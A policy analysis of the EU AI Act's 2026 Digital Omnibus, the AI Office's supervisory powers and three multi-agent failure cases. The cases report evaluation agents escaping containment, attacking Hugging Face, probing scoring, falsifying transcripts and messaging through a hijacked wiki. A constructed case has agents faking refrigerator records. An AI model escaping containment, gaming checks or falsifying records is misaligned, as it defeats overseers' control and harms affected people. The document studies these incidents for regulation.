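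In the same month, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. Both rules would have helped people harmed by several high-risk agents at once, who rarely have the records needed to prove who did what.

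In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause within days. But on 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. It said that technical standards were late and that many governments had not yet designated their supervisory authorities, so companies would have had to follow rules that nobody had explained in enough detail.

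Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

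### Later dates and a wider exemption

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems sold before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national regulatory sandbox per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
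| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus barely changed the rules for general-purpose models, so the Commission's strongest current powers over agents are its powers over the models they run on.

The case for delaying the high-risk rules was reasonable, because it is hard to show that a system is resilient enough without a standard for measuring resilience. But nothing in the Omnibus requires the delayed standards to cover interaction between agents, so the extra time may not improve the rules for such interaction.

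The Commission proposed a flexible start date. The duties for Annex III uses would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which give companies more certainty but remove the Commission's option of starting the duties early.

The delay may also have suspended five of the fourteen delegated powers until December 2027, including those over the high-risk list and the technical documentation. The European Union expressly exempted the duty to issue classification guidelines from the delay, but not these powers. If they are suspended, the Commission will have only 20 months, instead of 36, to use them before the first delegation ends.

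The delay also adds 16 months' worth of new products to the exemption for systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a system sold before the start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations.

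Suppose that in June 2027 a company launches an agent that screens job applicants. It can keep selling that agent after December without the risk management, logs or human oversight that the Act requires of a competitor's agent launched a month after the cutoff. If both agents were involved in an incident, an authority might have usable logs from only one of them.

This exemption may not last long for most agents, because providers change them often. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. But that gives providers a reason to keep an old model running, even if a newer one is better at refusing to copy another agent's mistakes. Public authorities that use high-risk systems, and the providers of those systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

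### Fewer implementing powers and a new power to lighten duties

In recital 41, the European Union says the Commission should set uniform conditions for applying certain rules "only where strictly necessary". For this reason, it removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts. Two were for approving codes of practice, and the third was for the plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

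The loss is limited. The Commission can still impose common rules on marking AI-generated content if it finds the relevant code inadequate, and the Omnibus added some implementing powers, for example over the governance of sandboxes. A recital can't stop the Commission from using a power it still has, but the phrase gives opponents an argument against using it. For example, if the Commission wanted a binding format for logs of exchanges between agents, governments could ask why a voluntary one wouldn't be enough.

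The main new delegated power, in Article 2(13), only lets the Commission reduce duties. It covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. If product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as a particular duty in the AI Act, the Commission can limit that duty, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions, and the extent of each limit.

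The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include two of the Act's few provisions that mention interaction with other AI systems: the duty to consider misuse that results from it and the duty to make systems resilient to errors that arise from it. EU law on medical devices, for example, already requires makers to reduce risks from harmful interaction between software and its IT environment, and the Commission could treat that requirement as equivalent. That equivalence would be doubtful if the IT environment included other companies' agents, because they can change their behaviour in response to the device in ways that an ordinary hospital network does not.

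The power doesn't extend to Article 72, so providers will still have to analyse their systems' interactions with other AI systems after sale. A delegated act could also state that it leaves the duties on interaction in place.

The Omnibus moved most of the AI rules for machines out of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, in time to apply by 2 August 2028. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on resilience and on monitoring after sale, so the Commission could use them to specify what a robot maker has to check about other makers' robots. This could be useful in warehouses, where robots from several makers often share a floor and each may run on its own maker's AI. But the Commission could only carry over duties that the AI Act already contains.

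### The AI Office as sole supervisor

The Omnibus also strengthened the Commission. Under Article 75, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises providers whose systems are built on their own company's or group's model, except in some sensitive sectors. The same goes for systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

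| Agent | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's own model | AI Office |
| A start-up's purchasing agent that runs on Anthropic's model | National authority |
| An agent built into a very large online marketplace | AI Office, whoever made the model |
| A high-risk agent that helps to run an electricity grid | National authority, even if one company made both agent and model |

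The original Act let the Office supervise systems whose provider also made the model. The Omnibus made this competence exclusive, extended it to company groups and platforms, and specified the powers that go with it. The Commission had proposed to define these powers later by implementing act, but Parliament and the Council wrote most of them into the law.

Under Articles 75a to 75d, the Office can demand information, order a company to keep its records, and require access to a system and explanations of how it works. It can also inspect premises, copy files and question staff. If a company resists, the Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Commission has also drafted more detailed rules of procedure, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commented on them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation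 on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

This helps with ecosystem risk because one authority can now oversee several companies' agents. If the retailer's, supplier's and bank's agents came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each ran on its maker's own model, the Office would supervise all three makers. It could order each maker to keep its records, and then compare those records itself. Before the Omnibus, national authorities could have divided that work.

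The new arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the retailer, the supplier and the bank are deployers, so national authorities still supervise them unless they belong to the same group as the agent's provider. Second, a national authority that suspects one of the providers can't act on its own. It has to send a reasoned request to the Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act.

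The more serious weakness is that the Office has few duties to enforce. The Omnibus made it the sole supervisor of many leading agents but postponed most of the rules it could have applied to them. Until December 2027, an agent's provider has to comply with the bans, the transparency duties and a mild duty to support its staff's understanding of AI. Even after that, programming and purchasing agents usually won't be high-risk. The Office can order a company to keep records only when it needs them to check compliance.

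Article 75b may partly make up for this, because it lets a company under investigation offer commitments that the Office can make binding. EU competition law has a similar procedure, and in Alrosa (C-441/07 P, 2010) the Court of Justice accepted that companies offering commitments may concede more than the Commission could have imposed on them. If the same reasoning applies here, two providers under investigation could each promise to warn the other about harmful exchanges between their agents, which neither guidelines nor a delegated act could require. But the Office would first need reasonable grounds to suspect each provider of breaking an existing rule, and both would have to be willing to offer commitments.

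### Agenda, staff, costs and vetoes

Political pressure can stop the Commission from using a power it has by keeping the subject off the agenda, leaving the Commission short of staff, making a new duty look too expensive or raising the threat of a veto. The evidence is good for the first two effects and weaker for the others.

The clearest sign of the agenda is the work the Commission has to do anyway. The table lists the main tasks from the Omnibus.

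| Task | Deadline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on overlaps with product law | 1 August 2027 | Less duplicated work |
| Delegated act under Article 2(13) | 2 August 2027 | Lighter duties for AI in products |
| Guidance and template for monitoring plans | 2 September 2027 | Clearer duties |
| Delegated acts on AI in machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | Moving duties to another law |
| Short documentation form for smaller companies | None | Less paperwork |
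| Guidelines on simpler quality management for smaller companies | None | Less paperwork |

With its proposal, the European Commission also listed a dozen sets of guidelines it was preparing, on subjects from incident reports to substantial modification. None was about agents, although the Commission wrote in the same document that the AI Office would need to consider the "unique challenges posed by agentic AI" and develop strategies for them. Some of the planned guidelines can still cover agents, as the drafts on transparency and high-risk classification do. But work on agents has to compete with tasks that have a legal deadline, and the Commission had already given lower priority to the criteria for designating models.

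The European Commission also appears to have hired new staff for the extra supervision that the Omnibus created, not to study new risks. It calculated that its new supervisory tasks would take 53 full-time staff and that it could move 15 of them from other work. That left 38 to hire, and McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Office was expanding by exactly 38 people.

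The 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described is separate, and Uuk cites a late-September *New York Times* report that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. The article predicts that such a small team will mostly respond to complaints. Relying on complaints would work badly for ecosystem risk, because someone who loses money to a chain of agents often can't tell whom to complain about.

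The European Union asked in recital 29 for enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge, but the Commission had planned to fill only five of the 53 posts with officials and the rest with contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. It budgeted about €12 million for all of this up to the end of 2027, mostly by moving money from other parts of its digital programme. Contract staff can be excellent engineers, but the Office may lose their knowledge when their contracts end, and few people have the experience needed to test groups of agents.

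Cost assessments make it easier to remove duties than to add them. The European Commission estimated that the Omnibus could save between €297 million and €433 million. It didn't prepare a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real alternatives to compare. A new duty for agents would probably need one, since the Commission's rules call for a full assessment when a measure is likely to have significant effects.

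Suppose the Commission wanted 2,000 providers to test their agents alongside other companies' agents, at €20,000 each. That would cost €40 million, roughly a tenth of the savings it has just announced. The benefit would be a lower chance of failures that have mostly not happened yet, which nobody has a good way to price. The Commission can describe this benefit in words, as it did for some benefits of the Omnibus. But it has promised to cut burdens by a set percentage, and only the cost would count towards that target.

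The evidence that Parliament or the Council might veto a delegated act is weaker, because the Commission has not yet sent them one under the AI Act. The 423 votes for the Omnibus exceed the 361 that Parliament needs to block a delegated act. But those members voted for a package that also banned AI-generated intimate images and strengthened the AI Office, so many of them may welcome stricter rules on agents. About a quarter of those who voted abstained, and the totals alone don't show whether they wanted lighter or stricter rules.

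Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission wanted to stop requiring registration of systems that use the exemption from the high-risk list, and to shift the duty on AI literacy from companies to public authorities. Parliament and the Council kept both duties for companies in a milder form. The stronger evidence comes from the Council's side, where most governments told the Commission in 2025 that they saw no need for new bans or high-risk uses. A cautious Commission would probably drop an unpopular draft after hearing the national experts, long before anyone had to vote against it.

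### What each side wants

Companies and governments that want lighter rules can point to real problems. The standards were late, and many of the 513 responses to the Commission's call for evidence on the digital package asked for simpler application of the rules. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the Act confusing in June 2025 and suggested a pause. Those who want lighter rules can also argue, with good reason, that a binding rule on agents could lock in bad tests, because nobody yet has reliable methods for testing large groups of agents. This is a reason to begin with reporting and shared experiments, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because companies are already deploying the agents.

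The Commission says it needs to apply the law it has. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Like Virkkunen, the Commission pointed to the duties that cover an advanced model's whole life cycle, which is a fair answer to the fear that one company loses control of one model.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the Office's powers over models that are still in testing. The Act is product legislation, and many of its duties depend on a company placing something on the market. The Commission promised in its Omnibus proposal to prioritise guidance on the Act's research exemptions. It had medical researchers particularly in mind, but the guidance could also settle when a test that affects real systems stops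 being exempt.

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers are sufficient. He told Soares that the Commission must give the Office the political backing, resources and expertise to use them. He also wants clearer rules and fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies. The civil society groups behind November's open letter take a similar view. They want the EU to verify companies' claims because, Uuk says, the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

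There is good evidence for this position. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If a leading company misses a basic duty, enforcing that duty seems more urgent than writing another one. But more staff can't enforce a duty that doesn't exist. Even with 160 people, the Office would still have nobody to hold responsible for a group of agents.

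Those who want new law have so far concentrated on liability. Axel Voss, a German MEP from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has complained that the Commission neglected it, according to Uuk. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act. This could help with ecosystem risk, because a company that may have to pay for joint damage has a reason to keep good records and check which agents its own agent deals with, even if no authority requires it.

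The revised Product Liability Directive will do some of this for products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. But the claimant must normally show that a product was defective, and only private individuals can claim. The directive wouldn't help a company that loses money, or drivers who pay more because ten pricing agents all worked as designed. Gori also notes that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, and that it isn't clear how courts should treat this defence when the product is an agent that broke out.

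### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed any position

The summer's incidents came too late to affect the Omnibus. On 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Parliament and the Council had already signed the text. The votes are therefore weak evidence of what legislators would accept now.

Enforcement has become more active since then. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers in August. According to Uuk, its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered changes to the two companies' safety practices and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The incidents clearly affected the November questions. The August requests might have come anyway, since the Office's powers had begun three weeks earlier.

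Some AI companies have changed what they say in public. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development so that safety research can catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Von der Leyen responded that she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss it. But the proposal concerns how fast companies build new models, and none of these companies appears to have asked the EU to apply the high-risk rules sooner or to regulate how their agents interact.

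Voss, who has become one of the sharper critics, said after the incidents that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast developments and that enforcement falls short of what he would like. His criticism matters because it comes from the centre-right, which has generally favoured simplification. However, he was interested in liability before the incidents, having led Parliament's work on the directive that the Commission withdrew.

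The Commission may be less settled than its spokespeople suggest. According to the *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to step up regulation, and they worried about the economic and geopolitical damage if other countries didn't follow. That helps to explain why Brussels has put so much effort into an international agreement, which it is now pursuing through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. If other governments accepted similar rules, the competitiveness argument against extending the Act would be much weaker. Uuk reports that EU officials see a better chance of this since the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, although von der Leyen expects it to take time.

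## Three agent failures tested against the Commission's powers

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually detailed example of how a large group of agents can cause harm together, but one company ran all of them. The two hypothetical cases that follow split control among ten companies and then among thousands of small businesses. The dates for delegated acts follow the earlier timetable, which starts on 1 February 2027, without an extension.

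### Case 1: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

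Testing one agent at a time wouldn't have revealed the effects of the agents' interaction. Together they achieved things that none could have managed alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

This is the easiest kind of group failure for the Act to handle, because OpenAI made the models and ran the evaluation, so any duty would fall on OpenAI. The obvious provision is Article 55, which covers systemic risks. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Commission includes loss of control and cyber offence among its examples of such risks. The main dispute is whether the Act applies to testing.

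### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents. He also called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

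The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents reached real systems, but OpenAI never planned such a trial, so this exception helps the Commission less than it first appears to.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The wording of Article 55 supports this, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. But under Article 3(3), a company is the provider of a model only if it places that model on the market. If OpenAI never releases the internal model, on a literal reading the model has no provider, so nobody has duties under Article 55 for it.

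A Commission official took a narrower view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that Hugging Face operates worldwide, that the incident affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

If the duties apply throughout a model's life, OpenAI had to assess the risk of escape before it started the evaluation. On the official's view, however, the Commission can act only once containment has failed, which is too late to prevent the first attack. The official's view also has less support in the text. The nearest provision is Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies when people in the Union use their AI system's output, but breaking into a server would be an unusual way to use output.

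The Commission may not need to win this argument. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, and Stan called Sol OpenAI's flagship, which suggests that customers could already use it in July. OpenAI could object if it tested a different version from the one it sold, but the Commission would reply that both versions belong to the same model's lifecycle. A case based on Sol looks fairly strong, but one based on the internal model looks doubtful unless OpenAI releases it.

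OpenAI could also argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could fine model providers only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. The Commission would be safer basing a fine on failings that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI hadn't corrected.

### How the Commission responded

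Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. EU officials said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. They later handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

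On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. Virkkunen told the members that the AI Office's first requests had covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The experts warned that many incidents may go unreported.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission seems ready to defend its broader reading. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings and imposes a fine, the Court of Justice may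 eventually have to decide whether Article 55 covers testing, which would settle the question more firmly than guidelines could.

The Commission already has the procedural rules it needs. A regulation in force since 10 August, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers access to models, the choice of independent experts and proceedings that may end in a fine. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, evaluations commissioned by the AI Office can include access to source code.

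METR, by contrast, depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. But OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from the published report.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A rule that companies must keep records for six months is much less useful if agents can alter those records, so any new logging requirement should also make providers explain how they protect the logs.

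### What new measures would add

A delegated act could add an item to the second part of Annex XI, requiring providers of models with systemic risk to document how they contain groups of agents during evaluations and whether the agents communicated. The requirement could be in force by 29 August 2027. A delegated act can't amend Article 2, so it can't settle whether the Act covers testing. The requirement would help most with models that a company later releases, because the provider would have to explain what happened before the release.

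Guidelines on the research exemption could come sooner. The transparency guidelines took about two months to go from draft to approved text, while those on high-risk classification are still in draft after six. If the Commission published a draft in February 2027, the final text could be ready in spring, but autumn is more likely. The Commission could state in the guidelines that the exemption ends when a test has a foreseeable path to outside systems. That limit is sensible, but Scannell's objection shows that a company would probably contest it.

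Another OpenAI incident shows where guidance on reporting would help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to message one another. OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

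The wiki may not qualify as a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by results such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, and no delegated act can change that definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki fits neither category well. The Commission could invite providers to report unplanned communication between agents as a warning sign. Requiring them to report it would take a change in the law, although signatories could accept such a duty in a revised code.

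Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, sees restricting a model's sale as one of the Act's strongest tools. But Pandit told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to make clear what safety measures they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Such limits would do far more than market withdrawal for a model that only its developer uses, because that model was never on the market.

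None of this helps Hugging Face, the company under attack, very much. Article 55 requires the provider to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not to warn the company. No delegated power lets the Commission add a duty to warn.

### Case 2 (constructed): purchasing agents empty a market

Ten wholesalers buy infant formula from the same producers. Together they normally order 1,000 units a day, 100 each, and the producers can deliver up to 1,500. Each wholesaler uses a purchasing agent from a different provider. All the agents follow a reasonable rule of ordering a little more when competitors do, in case supplies run short.

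After a rumour about a factory, each agent raises its daily order by 10 units. Every day after that, it adds a fixed share of the latest rise it sees in the other nine agents' combined orders. If the share is *s* and there are *n* agents, then:

each rise = *s* × (*n* − 1) × the previous rise

If *s* × (*n* − 1) is below 1, orders settle, and each agent's order ends up 10 ÷ (1 − *s* × (*n* − 1)) units higher. At exactly 1, orders rise by the same amount every day, and above 1 they rise by a larger amount each day.

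| Share each agent adds | Each rise compared with the last | Total daily orders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 times | Settle at about 1,180 units, which the producers can deliver |
| 10% | 0.9 times | Settle at 2,000 units, a third more than the producers can deliver |
| 15% | 1.35 times | Never settle: about 1,660 units after four rises and 3,050 after seven |

With ten agents, the tipping point is a share of one ninth, or about 11%, but it depends on how many agents take part, which no provider controls. At a share of 10%, orders from ten agents settle, while orders from twelve keep growing because each rise is 1.1 times the last (0.1 × 11). A provider that tested four copies of the 15% agent would see each rise shrink to 0.45 times the last (0.15 × 3) and could reasonably conclude that the agent was safe.

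The calculation ignores budgets, warehouse space and rising prices, which would eventually stop the growth. At 15%, though, orders exceed the producers' capacity by the fourth rise, probably before those limits have much effect.

Under the current Act, hardly anyone has a relevant duty. Annex III doesn't list wholesale purchasing, so the agents aren't high-risk. The transparency duties don't help because the agents exchange orders only with other software. If the agents run on frontier models, the models' providers must assess systemic risk, but copying a share of a competitor's increase doesn't require high-impact capabilities. None of the systemic risks in the statement that Fortune quotes resembles a market shortage. Competition law is also hard to apply because the wholesalers haven't agreed on anything.

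Whether the Commission could add the ordering agents to the high-risk list by delegated act depends on what the wholesalers sell. If they sold printer paper, the agents would fit none of the eight areas. But the Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers large food wholesalers, so the Commission could try to list their ordering agents under critical infrastructure. A shortage of infant formula threatens babies' health, which would help the Commission show a risk comparable to that of the uses already listed. It would still need evidence that ordering agents can cause such a shortage, and a calculation like the one above wouldn't be enough.

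The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, so the new entry couldn't have any effect before then. If the Commission has to wait until that day to use its Article 7 power, the three-month objection period would delay the entry until about the end of March 2028.

Listing would require each provider to manage foreseeable risks, but only through its own system. The simplest safeguard is a cap on each agent's orders. A cap of 140 units a day would keep total daily orders from exceeding 1,400. But a provider can choose the right cap only if it knows how many buyers there are and how much the producers can deliver. The wholesalers can't safely agree on a cap either, because an agreement between competitors to limit their purchases could break competition law.

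Article 82 would be more useful. It lets a national authority require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. An authority could tell all ten providers to set a ceiling, even though none had broken a rule. But it would have to evaluate each system and explain why that system presents a risk when the danger comes from all ten together. The authority could probably win that argument once the shortage had begun, because each agent would be visibly adding to it.

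Guidelines could help the authority act earlier. The template for monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027, could include a field for how strongly an agent's orders respond to other buyers' orders. With that figure from all ten providers, an authority could estimate how close the market was to its tipping point. But the template is voluntary and applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover these agents unless the Commission first listed them as high-risk. Guidelines on Article 15(4) would help even less, because no agent has made an error.

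A shop that can't get infant formula would also struggle to find anyone to complain to. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, people and companies can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report suspected infringements by the providers it supervises, but in this case nobody has infringed anything. Listing would not give anyone a duty to watch total demand, and the Act would still not cover the same spiral in most other goods.

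### Case 3 (constructed): small open models spread a harmful shortcut

Four thousand restaurants and food shops use agents to keep temperature records for their refrigerators. Sixty small companies built these agents on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model has the same size and training as the eight-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

A sensor fails, and an agent fills the gap in the record with the previous day's temperatures. The inspection software accepts the record. The agent saves this solution in a public library of scripts that other agents search, and within weeks hundreds of agents are hiding broken sensors in the same way. Some of the refrigerators those sensors monitored have also failed, and customers fall ill.

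Parts of this have already happened. In July, OpenAI's agents used much of their communication to share ways to cheat, and the German wiki incident showed that agents can pass messages through a public website for months. In Vaid's experiments, small open models copied cheats that a grader had accepted. But the two real incidents involved OpenAI's agents, and Vaid's models were solving programming problems. Nobody has yet shown a harmful habit spreading on this scale among small models in everyday use.

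A provider could detect this problem more easily than the formula shortage. Without any other company's agent, it could disconnect a sensor, put the false script in the library and see what its own agent does. But none of the sixty companies has a duty to run this test, because Annex III doesn't list record-keeping in restaurants. Article 2(12) also exempts agents released under a free and open-source licence from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties.

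The models' providers don't have to do much more. Even added together, the three models took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a quarter of the compute threshold. If the models are fully open-source, their providers need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

Some of those providers may not think of themselves as AI businesses. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act. A university group that publishes a model this way would struggle to track what thousands of agents do with it.

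The Commission could use designation without waiting for a delegated act. The scientific panel could send an alert about each of the three models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on such alerts even before it had its full powers, so a decision during 2027 is conceivable. But designation would be hard to justify because the models' capabilities are ordinary, and the Commission would have to rely on their impact. Four thousand businesses are well below the 10,000 registered business users that create a presumption of high impact, and nobody registers to use a downloaded model.

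From 29 August 2027, a new designation criterion based on behaviour among other agents could make the decision easier to defend. The provider could then train its next version to report a broken sensor. But the provider couldn't change the copies already running in the restaurants, and their owners would have no duty to replace them.

Documentation rules and guidelines would achieve less. An extra item in the first part of Annex XI would not apply to these models, because they fall under the open-source exemption. Guidelines could say that scripts an agent adopts from a library are part of the system, but this would not matter for agents that aren't high-risk, because the Act doesn't require anyone to reassess them after such a change.

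The European Commission has also opened a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Any of the sixty could use it to tell the AI Office what it had noticed, although the channel is meant for reporting suspected infringements by model providers. If several did, the Office might connect the reports before an inspector did. The Office still couldn't use the Act to order the library's operator to remove the script, which would probably be the quickest remedy.

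Other laws cover some of the harm. EU food hygiene rules make each restaurant responsible for keeping food cold. The revised Product Liability Directive could help customers who fall ill, because an agent that falsifies safety records is probably defective. But these laws deal with one restaurant or one product at a time, so an inspector could find fifty false records without discovering the script that links them.

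### The cases compared

The table assumes that the Commission uses each instrument as fully as the Act allows.

| Instrument | Case 1: Hugging Face | Case 2: formula shortage | Case 3: false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing duties and enforcement | **Partly reached.** Article 55 covers a released model, but its application to an internal one is in dispute. | **Not reached.** No agent is high-risk, and nobody has broken a rule. | **Not reached.** The models are below the threshold, and the agents' use isn't on the list. |
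| Compute threshold and designation | **Reached.** OpenAI's leading models almost certainly count as posing systemic risk already. | **Not reached.** The spiral doesn't depend on a model's capabilities. | **Partly reached.** Designation is possible but hard to justify, and it can't change downloaded copies. |
| High-risk list | **Not reached.** Testing a model's hacking skills fits none of the eight areas. | **Partly reached.** Food wholesalers may fit under critical infrastructure, but most trade doesn't. | **Not reached.** Restaurant records fit none of the eight areas. |
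| Documentation requirements | **Partly reached.** The Commission can ask how agents behaved in groups, but can't extend the Act to testing. | **Partly reached.** New items would apply only after the Commission listed the agents. | **Not reached.** Open-source models are exempt, and the agents aren't high-risk. |
| Guidelines | **Partly reached.** They can interpret the research exemption, but a court may disagree. | **Partly reached.** They can suggest what to measure, but only for agents on the list. | **Not reached.** There is no relevant duty to interpret. |
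| Code of practice | **Partly reached.** OpenAI has signed, but incidents like the wiki fit the reporting categories poorly. | **Not reached.** The code covers models, and the problem is how buyers' agents respond to one another. | **Not reached.** The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. |
| Scheduled reviews | **Partly reached.** The 2028 report can assess how the AI Office handled the incident, but can't create a duty to warn victims. | **Partly reached.** The 2028 report can recommend a new area for trade, which needs a new law. | **Partly reached.** The 2029 evaluation can consider duties for small models, which also need a new law. |
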